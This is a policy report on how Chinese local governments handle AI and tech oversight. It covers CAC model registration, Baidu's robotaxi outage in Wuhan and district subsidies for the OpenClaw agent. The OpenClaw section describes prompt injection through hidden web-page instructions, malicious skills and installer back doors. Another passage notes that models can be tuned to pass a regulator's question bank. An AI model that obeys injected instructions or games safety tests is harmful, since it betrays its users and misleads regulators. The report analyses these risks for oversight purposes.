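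A company's application includes its self-assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, keyword list and test questions. The company also creates test accounts so the provincial office can try the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations. If the model's answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains it and the officials test it again. A company cannot formally fail, but the retraining and testing can continue for a long time.

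The national CAC completes and announces the registration. A service that directly calls a registered model can use a lighter procedure, which the provincial office completes on its own. For example, a company that builds a homework helper on DeepSeek's model would normally need only the lighter procedure. The totals below come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| | Full registration (*bei'an*) | Lighter registration (*dengji*) |
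|---|---|---|
| Covers | Public generative AI services | Applications and features that directly call a registered model |
| Where the company applies | Provincial office | Provincial office |
| Who completes it | National CAC | Provincial office |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Once an application is online, its provider must display the name and number of the registered model it uses. Bit Wise also found signs that officials stay in touch with providers after launch, as they do with ordinary online platforms.

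### Growth and geography

The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 188 in August 2024 and 302 in December 2024, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025, along with 435 lighter registrations. The CAC added 133 services in two months of 2026, compared with 188 in the first year of the rules.

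Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai together account for roughly three-fifths of the registered services nationwide, though their counts come from slightly different dates. Beijing had 325 by 28 October 2026, according to Jingbao's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Two weeks later Guangdong had 230, according to Yicai's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and Shanghai had 213, according to Cailianshe's *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

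In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, including filings for deepfake algorithms. Qian found that private companies drive development, and attributed the geographic clusters to local governments using public money to compete. Subsidies may well have contributed, but Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong already had the strongest companies and universities before the register existed, so the clusters alone cannot show how much the subsidies mattered.

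### Do provinces differ in speed or strictness?

There is little evidence about what provincial offices do, and Bit Wise's sources contradicted each other. Some said that the offices ran their own tests, and others said that they only forwarded documents to the national CAC. Practice could differ between provinces, but Bit Wise called this speculation, and its interviews are now more than two years old.

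The CAC publishes only successful registrations. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36kr estimated that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models had registered. That is not a pass rate, because research institutes had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

The timing of provincial announcements is also a poor measure of how fast an office works, because one that publishes in large batches may work just as fast as one that publishes every week. Guangdong added 3 services on 11 November 2026 and another 36 on 24 November, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Beijing announced 106 lighter registrations on a single day, bringing its total to 352, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Shanghai had been announcing its lighter registrations in batches of 4 to 13. A fair comparison would need the date of each application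 and the number of testing rounds, ideally for similar models that one company registered in two provinces.

A provincial office also has good reason to be strict, because its tests focus on content, and anyone with a phone can check a chatbot's answers after launch. If a newly registered model insulted the Party leadership, the national CAC could see it within minutes and would know which office had handled the application. A city that tolerated a polluting factory was much more likely to go unnoticed.

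The national CAC can also refuse a model that a province has passed. This is a stronger safeguard if the CAC repeats the tests than if it relies on the province's results. One lawyer said in 2024, when the register held fewer than 200 services, that the CAC was already struggling with the volume and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. If it has since delegated more of the work, provincial offices now matter more.

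The central government has also pressed for easier registration. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' compliance costs. Provincial officials who approve models faster can therefore cite central policy, much as officials who build more data centres can.

Local discretion is clearest in the lighter procedure, where the provincial office makes the final decision. The stakes are usually lower because the underlying model has already passed the full assessment. However, an application can give a model abilities it lacked as a plain chatbot, such as access to a user's email, so the model's earlier test results may be of little use in judging the finished product.

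### Registration as a result to report

Local governments have begun to compete over registrations. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) that the city had registered more than 200 models, 30 per cent of the national total. It presented this figure, along with user numbers and the volume of daily requests, as a sign of a successful industry. Beijing also runs a weekday telephone line for applicants.

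In addition to its telephone line, Guangdong opened a joint laboratory for generative AI safety with partners from Hong Kong and Macao in September 2025. Nanfang Plus's *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026) describes the laboratory's work as lowering the cost of compliance for local companies and turning safety into an advantage for industry. Its testing system has a bank of about a million questions. Companies use the system to check themselves before applying, and it is also used for verification during registration and inspections after launch. At an event in Guangzhou in October 2026, 31 companies received their registration certificates and the laboratory opened new service centres, including one in Shantou.

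The laboratory exists partly to help local companies pass, but its own system is also used to check whether they should. A company could tune its model to that system and pass both registration and the later inspections without the model behaving any better on other questions. A bank of a million questions makes the answers harder to memorise, and small companies that could not afford good tests of their own probably do end up with safer products. An outside tester could use different questions to find out whether the models have mostly become safer or have mostly been tuned to the test. The national CAC may already be doing some of this if it runs its own tests before it decides.

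### Paying for each registration

Some governments pay companies to register models. The city of Fuzhou introduced one of the more detailed schemes in June 2026 in its *福州市促进人工智能产业发展若干措施*. Fuzhou Evening News reported that a company can receive up to 200,000 yuan for each model newly registered with the national CAC, and up to 100,000 yuan for each lighter registration with the provincial office. Payments are capped at 500,000 yuan per company per year, and the measures run until the end of 2028.

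These sums are smaller than those Guizhou and Shenzhen's Longgang district offer. Like compute vouchers, they probably matter less to leading developers than to small software companies. A small company may be unsure whether its product needs registering, and 100,000 yuan gives it a good reason to ask the provincial office instead of launching quietly. For companies like this, local promotion supports central oversight.

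Under Fuzhou's scheme, a company can reach the annual limit with two full registrations and one lighter one, or with five lighter ones. A company with a single assistant for shops, schools and clinics would therefore have some reason to present it as several applications, which would inflate the city's figures without making anyone safer.

The more serious worry is that rewards give local officials a reason to press for quicker decisions. Each approval costs the city money, so the reward itself is better understood as a sign that officials already value registrations. But once a city has budgeted for the rewards and reports the number of registrations as an achievement, a model stuck in testing starts to look like a missed target.

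Local officials' ability to get an unsuitable model approved depends on who pays and who decides. Fuzhou offers money for approvals that the national CAC and the Fujian provincial office decide, so its officials would have to lobby those higher-level bodies. In Guizhou, the province offers the money and a provincial office receives the applications, so the funder is closer to the process, but the national CAC still makes the final decision. There seems to be no public case of a city or province getting an unsuitable model approved through such lobbying, but testing happens in private, so an attempt would leave few traces whether or not it succeeded.

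Hangzhou's Shangcheng district has proposed paying for independent tests only after a successful registration. If a district paid for the tests whatever the result, companies would get the same help and officials would have no stake in the outcome.

### Enforcement by provincial offices

Regulators have been enforcing rules on AI services more actively since late 2025. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported that enforcement on AI and online platforms intensified significantly that November and December. In February 2026, cyberspace offices acted against false information that lacked the required AI label, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. In April, the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI applications, and it published the results of the first phase on 6 July, according to Merits & Tree.

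Other agencies also take part in enforcement. Jiangsu's communications administration, which reports to MIIT, published its first 2026 list of apps that had infringed users' rights. The national market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition involving AI. An AI company may therefore deal with several agencies, each with its own superiors in Beijing, and a friendly cyberspace office could not protect it from all of them.

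Campaigns of this kind suit the promotion tournament because a provincial office can earn credit by reporting how many services it has removed or corrected by Beijing's deadline. It is less clear how closely the offices check services between campaigns, or whether they choose easy targets. Small websites are easy to close, and nobody in the provincial government is likely to defend them.

No published case seems to exist of a provincial office punishing Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek for launching a service without registration, possibly because they comply. China Daily reported that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the register. In July 2026 the CAC announced the registration of seven AI services that run on phones, from Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Samsung and ZTE, according to The Beijing News. Companies of this size cannot launch a product unnoticed, and a delay costs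 them far more than preparing an application.

Smaller companies and those outside the AI industry seem more likely to break the rule, sometimes without knowing it. Many businesses now add a generative model to their customer service, marketing or training. In *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), the lawyers Zhu and Lü warn that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch such a feature directly.

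Provincial offices may also treat large local companies leniently. The absence of penalties is weak evidence for this, because officials can apply pressure more discreetly through registration. Keeping a model in testing for another month seriously hurts the developer, but neither such a delay nor a favour would appear in a list of penalties. To tell favours from pressure, researchers would have to compare how long large and small companies wait, both in their home province and elsewhere.

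### What the assessment covers

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has three chapters of requirements, on training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. An annex lists 31 main risks in training data and generated content, grouped into five categories. The first covers violations of "core socialist values". The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical advice.

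A 2023 draft of the data requirements would have made developers blacklist any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material was illegal or harmful, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The final standard has more on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has permission. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

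The CAC's figures give some reason to share this doubt. Article 17 requires providers to file modifications as well as new services. Yet the CAC announced a change to only one registered service in September and October 2026, when the register held more than a thousand. Developers must have updated far more models. Officials may handle most updates without announcing them, or they may not reassess updated models at all. In that case, a model could become much more capable after passing its assessment and keep the same registration.

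The assessment largely leaves out severe risks from frontier models, and none of the standard's chapters is about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The refusal questions may help a little, since a model trained to refuse illegal requests will probably also refuse some requests about weapons. But these questions test whether a model gives acceptable answers, so a model could do well on them and still do badly on the Shanghai laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities.

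MIIT is developing its own safety benchmark. In July 2026 one of its institutes, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help create it, as reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The institute considers existing frameworks inadequate. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will use automated attacks and human reviewers to check for false statements, leaked data and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions.

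The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, as the existing standard does, so MIIT's institute has probably adopted the same list. The benchmark's jailbreak tests could make it harder to misuse a model for an attack, but none of the six dimensions measures how much damage such misuse could do. The project also gives MIIT, which promotes the industry, a role in testing the models that the CAC registers, and companies will help write the test. Chen does not report any plan to require a good score for registration.

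Companies also need to register only when they want to offer a service to the public. A developer can train a much more capable model and use it internally for months without applying, and releasing the model's weights or licensing it abroad raises separate questions. For public services, though, the CAC already has access to the model before launch and the power to hold it back, which are what a regulator of severe risks would need most. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new system. Most provincial offices would then need outside help, because people trained to judge political answers are unlikely to know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

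## Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan

The national CAC decides whether a developer can launch a chatbot, but a company that wants to run driverless taxis needs permits from the city. Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, issued them earlier than almost any other Chinese city. Apollo Go, the taxi service of the internet company Baidu, benefited most and built its largest fleet there. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of its cars stopped in Wuhan's traffic, and regulators reportedly responded by freezing new permits across the country.

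### How the fleet grew

The science ministry made Baidu the national champion for autonomous vehicles in 2017. Baidu is headquartered in Beijing, so Wuhan was competing to host the fleet rather than protecting a local company.

The commercial programme began in May 2022 in the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone. By August it had 20 cars, five of which could operate within a 13-square-kilometre area, according to China Daily's *Baidu's robotaxis achieve commercial operation in Junshan New City* (2022). Cheng and Lim count Wuhan among the first places in China to allow fully driverless commercial rides on public roads. National law had not yet settled who would be liable if such a car hit someone.

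The fleet then grew quickly, as shown by later figures in China Daily's *Baidu's robotaxi business a success in Wuhan* (2023) and Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

| Date | Baidu's cars in Wuhan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 20 | China Daily |
| February 2023 | More than 100 | China Daily |
| 2024 | More than 400 | Cheng and Lim |
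| Late 2024 | More than 1,000 | Caixin Global |

The last two figures probably come from different counts, but either way the fleet grew at least twentyfold in under three years.

City officials had a clear interest in this growth. According to Hubei Daily (2024), Wuhan was the first Chinese city to publish a policy for commercial trials of fully driverless cars, and did so to get ahead in a new industry. By the end of 2023 it had opened about 3,400 kilometres of road to testing, in 12 districts with more than 7.7 million people. The newspaper ranked Wuhan first in the country for both road length and number of districts, which suit the promotion tournament because they are easy to count and compare.

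### Warnings in 2024

On 7 July 2024 an Apollo Go car collided with a pedestrian in Wuhan. By then residents had left 324 messages about the service on the city's online message board, according to the technology site 钛媒体. They described cars that stood still at green lights, drove into the middle of a junction on red, or stalled while turning and blocked the road.

The committee that runs the development zone replied that the vehicle was a test car still being adjusted, and promised that the zone's traffic police would talk to the company regularly. The committee's main job is to develop the zone's economy, so it wanted Baidu there while also handling residents' complaints about the company's cars.

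Cheng and Lim treat the collision as a sign of gaps in oversight. One collision is weak evidence, since Wuhan's driverless services filled nearly 1.2 million orders in a year and human drivers hit pedestrians too. The complaints about stalling look more important in hindsight. Officials learned from them that stationary cars were already disrupting traffic, though the complaints do not show that the 2026 outage had the same cause.

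Regulators froze new permits for several months in late 2024 to calm Wuhan residents, who had protested that the cars would put taxi drivers out of work, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators began issuing permits again in early 2025. Beijing could therefore stop the industry's expansion well before the outage.

### The outage

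Baidu's driverless taxis began stopping in the middle of Wuhan's roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 were affected, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours inside. Police reported no injuries. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

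Baidu's emergency support also struggled. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, according to FintecDaily (2026). When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an operator and got out. Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and the passenger had to call the customer service line more than 20 times to reach anyone, iFeng Tech (2026) reported. The support team may have been far too small to help a hundred stranded cars at once.

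The cause is still unclear. Police initially blamed a "system failure", Baidu's operator told the passenger there was a network fault, and iFeng Tech described a failure in the company's cloud system. An industry insider suggested that the cars had detected a problem and stopped as a precaution. These explanations are compatible, since a network or cloud failure could have triggered the stop.

Something similar happened to Waymo, Google's sister company, in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can handle dead traffic lights, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote team before proceeding. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) explains that during a large blackout many cars sent requests at once while the mobile network was down, which caused a traffic jam.

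Stopping may be sensible when one car has a problem, but if many cars stop because of the same problem, they can block a city's roads. The danger depends partly on how many cars rely on one system, so tests of individual cars could easily miss it. Officials who measure success by fleet size have little reason to raise this risk.

Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities were investigating and would publish their findings. In late July Bloomberg reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily found in September that Baidu had still not explained the fault or what it had changed. No explanation seems to have been published since then.

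### The central response

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended its taxi service throughout Wuhan. The central government responded on 14 April, when officials from MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport held a meeting on road tests. Bloomberg said officials from cities with robotaxis or autonomous-driving pilots also took part. Wang and Woo reported for Reuters that the ministries told local governments to review their own pilots, correct any problems and supervise tests more closely. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) described this as a nationwide campaign.

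The ministries also planned to assess the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). But in the meantime they had asked cities to examine pilots that the cities had approved, so a city that found serious problems would have had to explain why it had issued the permits.

Later in April, Bloomberg reported the freeze, citing anonymous sources. Companies could not add driverless taxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the three ministries did not respond to its questions. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

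Local rule-making also continued. On 6 May Chongqing issued rules for testing self-driving vehicles on its motorways, with the stated aim of speeding up their commercial use while controlling the risks. This suggests that the city's officials expected expansion to resume. It did not necessarily breach the freeze, because a city can write rules without issuing permits.

### How permits and the Wuhan service returned

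According to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (Bloomberg, in The Star, 2026), the industry-wide review ended in late June. By 24 July, regulators had begun issuing permits again, gradually and only in some cities. One of the first permits let the company Momenta run trials in Shenzhen, where the local government had amended its rules to lower barriers to entry and explore opening the whole city to driverless taxis.

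Bloomberg's report does not mention any new safety conditions for the permits, and the results of the review do not seem to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies had to fix anything before they could expand again.

Wuhan residents had seen Apollo Go cars on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could book rides again in three districts, iFeng Tech reported. The service had been closed for about four months. FintecDaily described a limited restart on suburban roads, away from the crowded centre, and some users in one of the districts waited a long time without finding a car.

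In its third-quarter results, summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Baidu cited progress in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but did not mention Wuhan. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 per cent from the previous quarter. Baidu also said it had maintained an excellent safety record, although it had not publicly explained why more than 100 of its cars had stopped.

MIIT has announced a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers will have to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life and test the driving system in simulation, on test grounds and on roads. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026) reported that public consultation on the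 draft closed on 13 April, the day before the three ministries met, so the drafting almost certainly began before the outage and was not prompted by it.

The standards that seem most relevant to the outage are still unfinished. In September MIIT was working on a standard for sharing data about safety incidents, according to National Business Daily (2026). Xinhua reported that in October MIIT's vice-minister, Xin Guobin, promised faster work on a standard for monitoring vehicles in operation. He also said that MIIT would be cautious about approving vehicles for road pilots but would speed up large-scale demonstrations of self-driving.

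### Who could stop the cars

Cities have most of the everyday powers over self-driving vehicles. By July 2026, localities had issued more than 20,000 licences for tests and demonstrations and opened over 57,000 kilometres of road to the vehicles, according to Xinhua.

Draft rules from Xiamen show how a Chinese city can divide the oversight of driverless vehicles. The industry bureau coordinates the pilot programmes and checks that each vehicle has the required national approval. The transport bureau supervises commercial trials, while the traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with accidents. The draft thus gives the leading role to a bureau that also promotes industry. Wuhan's arrangements may differ.

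Xiamen's draft and Chongqing's rules cite a national norm on road tests and demonstrations that MIIT issued in 2021. Some national guidance therefore already existed at the time of Wuhan's early permits, although the law on liability was unfinished. The norm's title mentions only testing and demonstrations, while Xiamen's draft adds a third category for commercial trials. The national rules may have been weakest for commercial services like the one Baidu was expanding.

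The ministries control national standards and the approval of vehicles for production, and the reported freeze shows that they can also halt expansion everywhere. The freeze was a crude tool, because it penalised Pony.ai and WeRide for Baidu's failure and did nothing about fleets that were already large.

It is less clear who ordered the suspension in Wuhan. The suspension began the day after the outage and two weeks before the ministries met, so Baidu or the city probably made the first decision. If the city did, its officials were willing to suspend the flagship service they had promoted. If Baidu acted alone, the suspension is weak evidence about local oversight.

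### Selective oversight and Meituan's drones

Cheng and Lim use Wuhan to illustrate what they call selective oversight, the practice of deferring or relaxing requirements for important companies. Officials approve early projects through pilot zones instead of enforcing incomplete national standards. The company can then grow and influence technical standards before the national rules are final.

Cheng and Lim's second example is Meituan's drone deliveries in Shenzhen, which began two years before the national aviation regulator approved them. Meituan ran the trials under a city pilot for opening low-altitude airspace, and the city's guidelines for commercial flights were vague. Cheng and Lim argue that the pilot zone gave the company legal cover and a head start over competitors.

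They also suggest that companies cultivate local officials to keep such arrangements going. They cite a study of 6,541 annual company records from 2007 to 2018, which found that Chinese companies spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed. This finding supports the idea that companies invest in relationships with officials, but it is not evidence about Baidu in Wuhan or Meituan in Shenzhen.

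Selective oversight includes both ignoring a national rule and allowing something that national rules do not yet cover. Wuhan, like Shenzhen, mostly fits the second case, since Cheng and Lim do not identify a specific safety requirement that either city waived.

### Did local permissiveness weaken oversight?

Wuhan is arguably to blame because it let Baidu, a national champion, build a very large fleet before China had binding safety standards for driverless cars. The city counted roads and districts as achievements, and no public record shows that it slowed the expansion after the complaints in 2024. By the time the cars stopped, the ministries had to deal with a fleet of more than 1,000 cars instead of 20, passengers depended on the service, and Baidu had a major business to protect.

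Beijing, however, had wanted cities to act first. It had assigned the field of autonomous vehicles to Baidu and issued a norm for local trials, and MIIT still says that the pilots should inform future laws and standards. This fits Heilmann's account of local experiments under central control. The ministries met within two weeks of the outage and reportedly froze expansion soon afterwards. Baidu lost its largest market for about four months, which suggests that local protection had not put it beyond Beijing's reach.

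The defence of the pilot system is convincing on Beijing's authority but weaker on safety. A good trial should produce lessons that other cities can use, but the authorities have not published the cause of the outage or the results of the review. They may have shared both privately with companies and local officials. However, Shenzhen was already lowering barriers to entry when permits resumed, and outsiders cannot check whether it had learned anything from Wuhan. A trial should also respond to early warnings, but the 2024 freeze was about taxi drivers' jobs.

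Wuhan can be criticized for letting driverless taxis expand rapidly while important safety questions were unresolved, but the record does not show that the city undermined a central safety rule. The central government shares responsibility for this, because it encouraged commercial trials for at least four years before publishing a mandatory standard.

### Evidence that would settle the question

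Wuhan's permit records would be the most useful evidence, because they would show what Baidu had to prove each time it added cars or districts and whether officials ever refused or delayed a request. If the city had required Baidu to test what would happen when many cars lost their connection at once, the outage would look more like the result of a failed test than of lax oversight. If the city had approved each expansion with few questions, Cheng and Lim's account would be stronger.

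Wuhan may have reported the 2024 collision and complaints to the ministries in Beijing, in which case central officials accepted the risk too. If it did not report them, the pilot system had a serious flaw, because the ministries cannot learn from a trial if they don't hear about its problems.

The reports of the outage mention only Wuhan, although Apollo Go operated in more than a dozen Chinese cities. Other fleets may have avoided the outage because their cities set stricter requirements for Baidu, or because they used separate servers. Researchers could compare the cities' requirements, and the comparison would be much more useful if they knew the technical cause.

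Local enforcement can be judged more fairly from July 2027, when the mandatory standard takes effect and gives cities a clear national rule to enforce. If some cities keep issuing permits to vehicles that do not meet it, they will be weakening central oversight, which Wuhan has not been shown to have done.

### A visible failure

This failure was unusually easy to notice because the cars blocked public roads, passengers called the police, and bystanders posted videos. Wuhan's officials could not have hidden it from Beijing. It was also easy to contain, because the cars were in one city and one company could take them all out of service.

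Beijing's response is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a danger that was hidden or spread quickly. A developer could train a model that gives useful help with cyberattacks without anyone outside the company noticing, and nobody could recall every copy once users had downloaded it. Waiting for a visible fault and then freezing permits may be an adequate, if costly, way to regulate taxis that stop in the road, but it would work much less well for such a model because the first visible fault could be a cyberattack.

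## District subsidies for the OpenClaw agent

Baidu's fleet in Wuhan grew over several years, but in March 2026 at least eight districts, high-tech zones and small cities offered support for OpenClaw within about a week. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can operate its user's computer and accounts. At the same time, central agencies were warning that a badly installed copy could give an attacker control of the whole computer.

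### How OpenClaw works

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. It is free and open-source. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that users choose the AI model it runs on. OpenClaw gives the model instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to email, calendars and messaging apps, and a memory of what it has done. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users call running it "raising a lobster".

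Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* describes a content director who, on his way home from work, asked OpenClaw to find a way to earn money by writing articles on WeChat. When he got home, a ten-page manual was on his screen.

An agent needs a great deal of access to work like this. OpenClaw can take over the keyboard and mouse, according to China Daily. It can also run system commands, read local files and install extensions. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on using the software safely, lists five dangers that follow from this:

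- Older versions accepted connections from the whole internet by default, and more than 340,000 copies worldwide were reachable that way.
- An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, which the agent reads and then obeys. This is called prompt injection.
- The agent can misunderstand its user and delete emails or send out passwords.
- Some of the add-ons that give it new abilities, called "skills", are malicious.
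- People who charge to install it may leave a back door for themselves.

An update can fix some of these problems. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for the Western Australian government, described a flaw in versions before 2026.1.29 that let a malicious website hijack the agent without any action by the user. Prompt injection is harder to fix, because reading web pages and acting on them is much of what people want the agent to do. By 10 March, the OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) had recorded data leaks, hijacked systems and fraud.

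### The warnings and the drafts

MIIT issued the first central warning on 5 February. It had found OpenClaw installations with "high security risks" from default or careless settings, according to Reuters' *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* (2026). The ministry asked users for better protection but did not ban the software. The main events of the following weeks were these:

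| Date in 2026 | Local governments | Central bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | | MIIT warns about insecure installations |
| 7 March | Longgang district in Shenzhen publishes ten draft measures | |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes 12 and the city of Changshu 13 | |
| 10 March | Longhua, another Shenzhen district, publishes ten; Hefei's high-tech zone has 15 by about this date | The national computer emergency team issues an alert |
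| 11 March | Nanjing's Qixia and Jiangning districts have measures by this date | MIIT's vulnerability database issues guidance; Bloomberg reports warnings to state firms and agencies |
| 14 March | Longgang holds an OpenClaw conference with the AI developer Moonshot | |
| 22 March | | The emergency team and an industry association publish guidelines |

Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, also joined in shortly after Hefei, according to Yuqi Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*.

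Longgang had a month to take account of MIIT's warning. But most of the drafts appeared before the emergency team's alert or on the same day, so the drafters could not have read it. The clearest local action after the later warnings was Longgang's conference, three days after Bloomberg's report.

The emergency team belongs to the CAC, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that the team warned on 10 March that weak default settings could let an intruder take full control of a system. The next day MIIT's database carried advice for users on reducing the risks. According to Gordon, Bloomberg reported that officials had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices.

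Cui's (2026) *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* reports that the guidelines of 22 March gave separate advice to individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. They told ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment and to keep it off their everyday office computers. ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage* reports that the guidelines also told users not to give it administrator rights or let it handle private data. This advice is sensible, but it rules out much of what made OpenClaw attractive, such as answering a user's email, which requires access to private data.

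Singapore, like China, issued advice about OpenClaw without banning it. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which its cybersecurity agency published in May, described both real productivity benefits and serious risks.

### What the districts offered

Most of the offers covered both OpenClaw and "one-person companies", businesses in which a founder uses AI to do work that would normally need staff. Press reports often added grants, investments and free services together. The table separates them as far as the published terms allow. It draws on the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026), a Xinhua roundup, Yuqi Cheng's comparison and local announcements.

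| Place | Grants (yuan) | Equity investment (yuan) | Free or discounted services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | 40% of an OpenClaw system, up to 2 million a year; up to 2 million for code and add-ons; up to 4 million for model projects | Up to 10 million | Installation, three months of computing, two months of housing; cheaper offices for 18 months |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | Up to 5 million for robots and inspection technology; up to 2 million for model projects | No amount reported | Offices rent-free for up to three years |
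| Changshu | Up to 3 million for platforms that install OpenClaw; up to 1 million a year for projects serving manufacturers | An AI fund, no amount reported | Installation, training and government data; 30 days of office space, housing and meals |
| Hefei high-tech zone | Part of a package of up to 10 million | Part of the same package | Data and chances to try products out |
| Longhua | Up to 20 million in support for key projects, type not specified | No separate amount reported | No details reported |
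| Qixia | Part of the fees for using leading Chinese models | No amount reported | Installation, developer tools and computing |

The distinction matters most in Longgang, where the draft offers one-person companies up to 10 million yuan in equity investment, which Gordon described as grants. The district's funds would buy a share of the company and could get their money back if it did well. The largest grant for a single project was 4 million yuan.

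Most companies would have received far less. A company that spent 5 million yuan on an OpenClaw system could claim 2 million from Longgang, the most the district would pay towards such a system. Longgang also offered 30 per cent off a "lobster box", a storage device with OpenClaw already installed. The day after it published the draft, the district began recruiting 100 people to test the box, according to The Standard.

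Changshu, a county-level city linked to Shanghai by high-speed rail, offered to subsidise founders' train trips between the two. Under its 13 measures, the city also promised up to 6 million yuan in combined support to founders selected for its talent programmes, according to GMT8 Press' *Changshu plans to support "one-person companies" with up to 6 million yuan* (2026).

Yuqi Cheng found that Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw in this round. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) lists Shanghai among the cities rolling out policies, but this is compatible with Cheng's finding. According to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*, Shanghai's support consisted of competitions, events, start-up incubation and introductions to investors. Both cities already had many AI companies and offered general vouchers for computing and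 AI models, so they had less need for a special offer to attract attention.

Yuqi Cheng thinks the districts had stopped measuring success by companies and jobs and were competing to host the most active agents and use the most computing power. The drafts support this only in part, since they still offer a lot of money for offices, housing and bringing in graduates. But a local government with a half-empty data centre would welcome software that keeps using computing power overnight.

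### Security in the drafts

Longgang's ten measures contain no security requirement for OpenClaw. They do require public data to be stripped of sensitive information before companies can use it, and they offer compliance advice to companies selling abroad. A company could therefore claim 40 per cent of the cost of its "digital employees" (the draft's term) without showing that it had fixed the default settings MIIT had warned about.

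The lobster boxes might have improved security a little. The district promoted its own box as a way to keep data on the user's network instead of in the cloud, and a separate device is closer than an office laptop to what the March guidelines recommended. However, an agent on a separate device can still follow instructions on a malicious web page and do harm through any account its owner connects to it.

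Wuxi's draft was much stricter, although it appeared a day before the emergency team's alert. Cloud platforms offering OpenClaw would have to give it only the access it needed for its task, block it from folders of sensitive data and hold regular drills in defending against attacks. The guidelines published two weeks later only recommended such precautions. Wuxi also wanted every OpenClaw installation to be certified as compatible with Chinese technology, to reduce supply-chain risk. That would probably help Chinese suppliers more than it would improve security, since software that runs well on Chinese chips can still carry out a hidden instruction.

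Wuxi also promised 500,000 yuan for specialised industrial models that completed national registration, such as models for inspecting products or predicting when machines need maintenance (Wuxi government, 2026). Like the registration payments in other cities, this offer would support a central government rule.

Changshu's draft addressed the malicious add-ons by offering money to companies that check and certify the security of OpenClaw skills. The amount depended on how many skills they certified each year and how well they did it. Paying by volume gives certifiers some reason to hurry, so the scheme's success would depend on how seriously the city judged quality.

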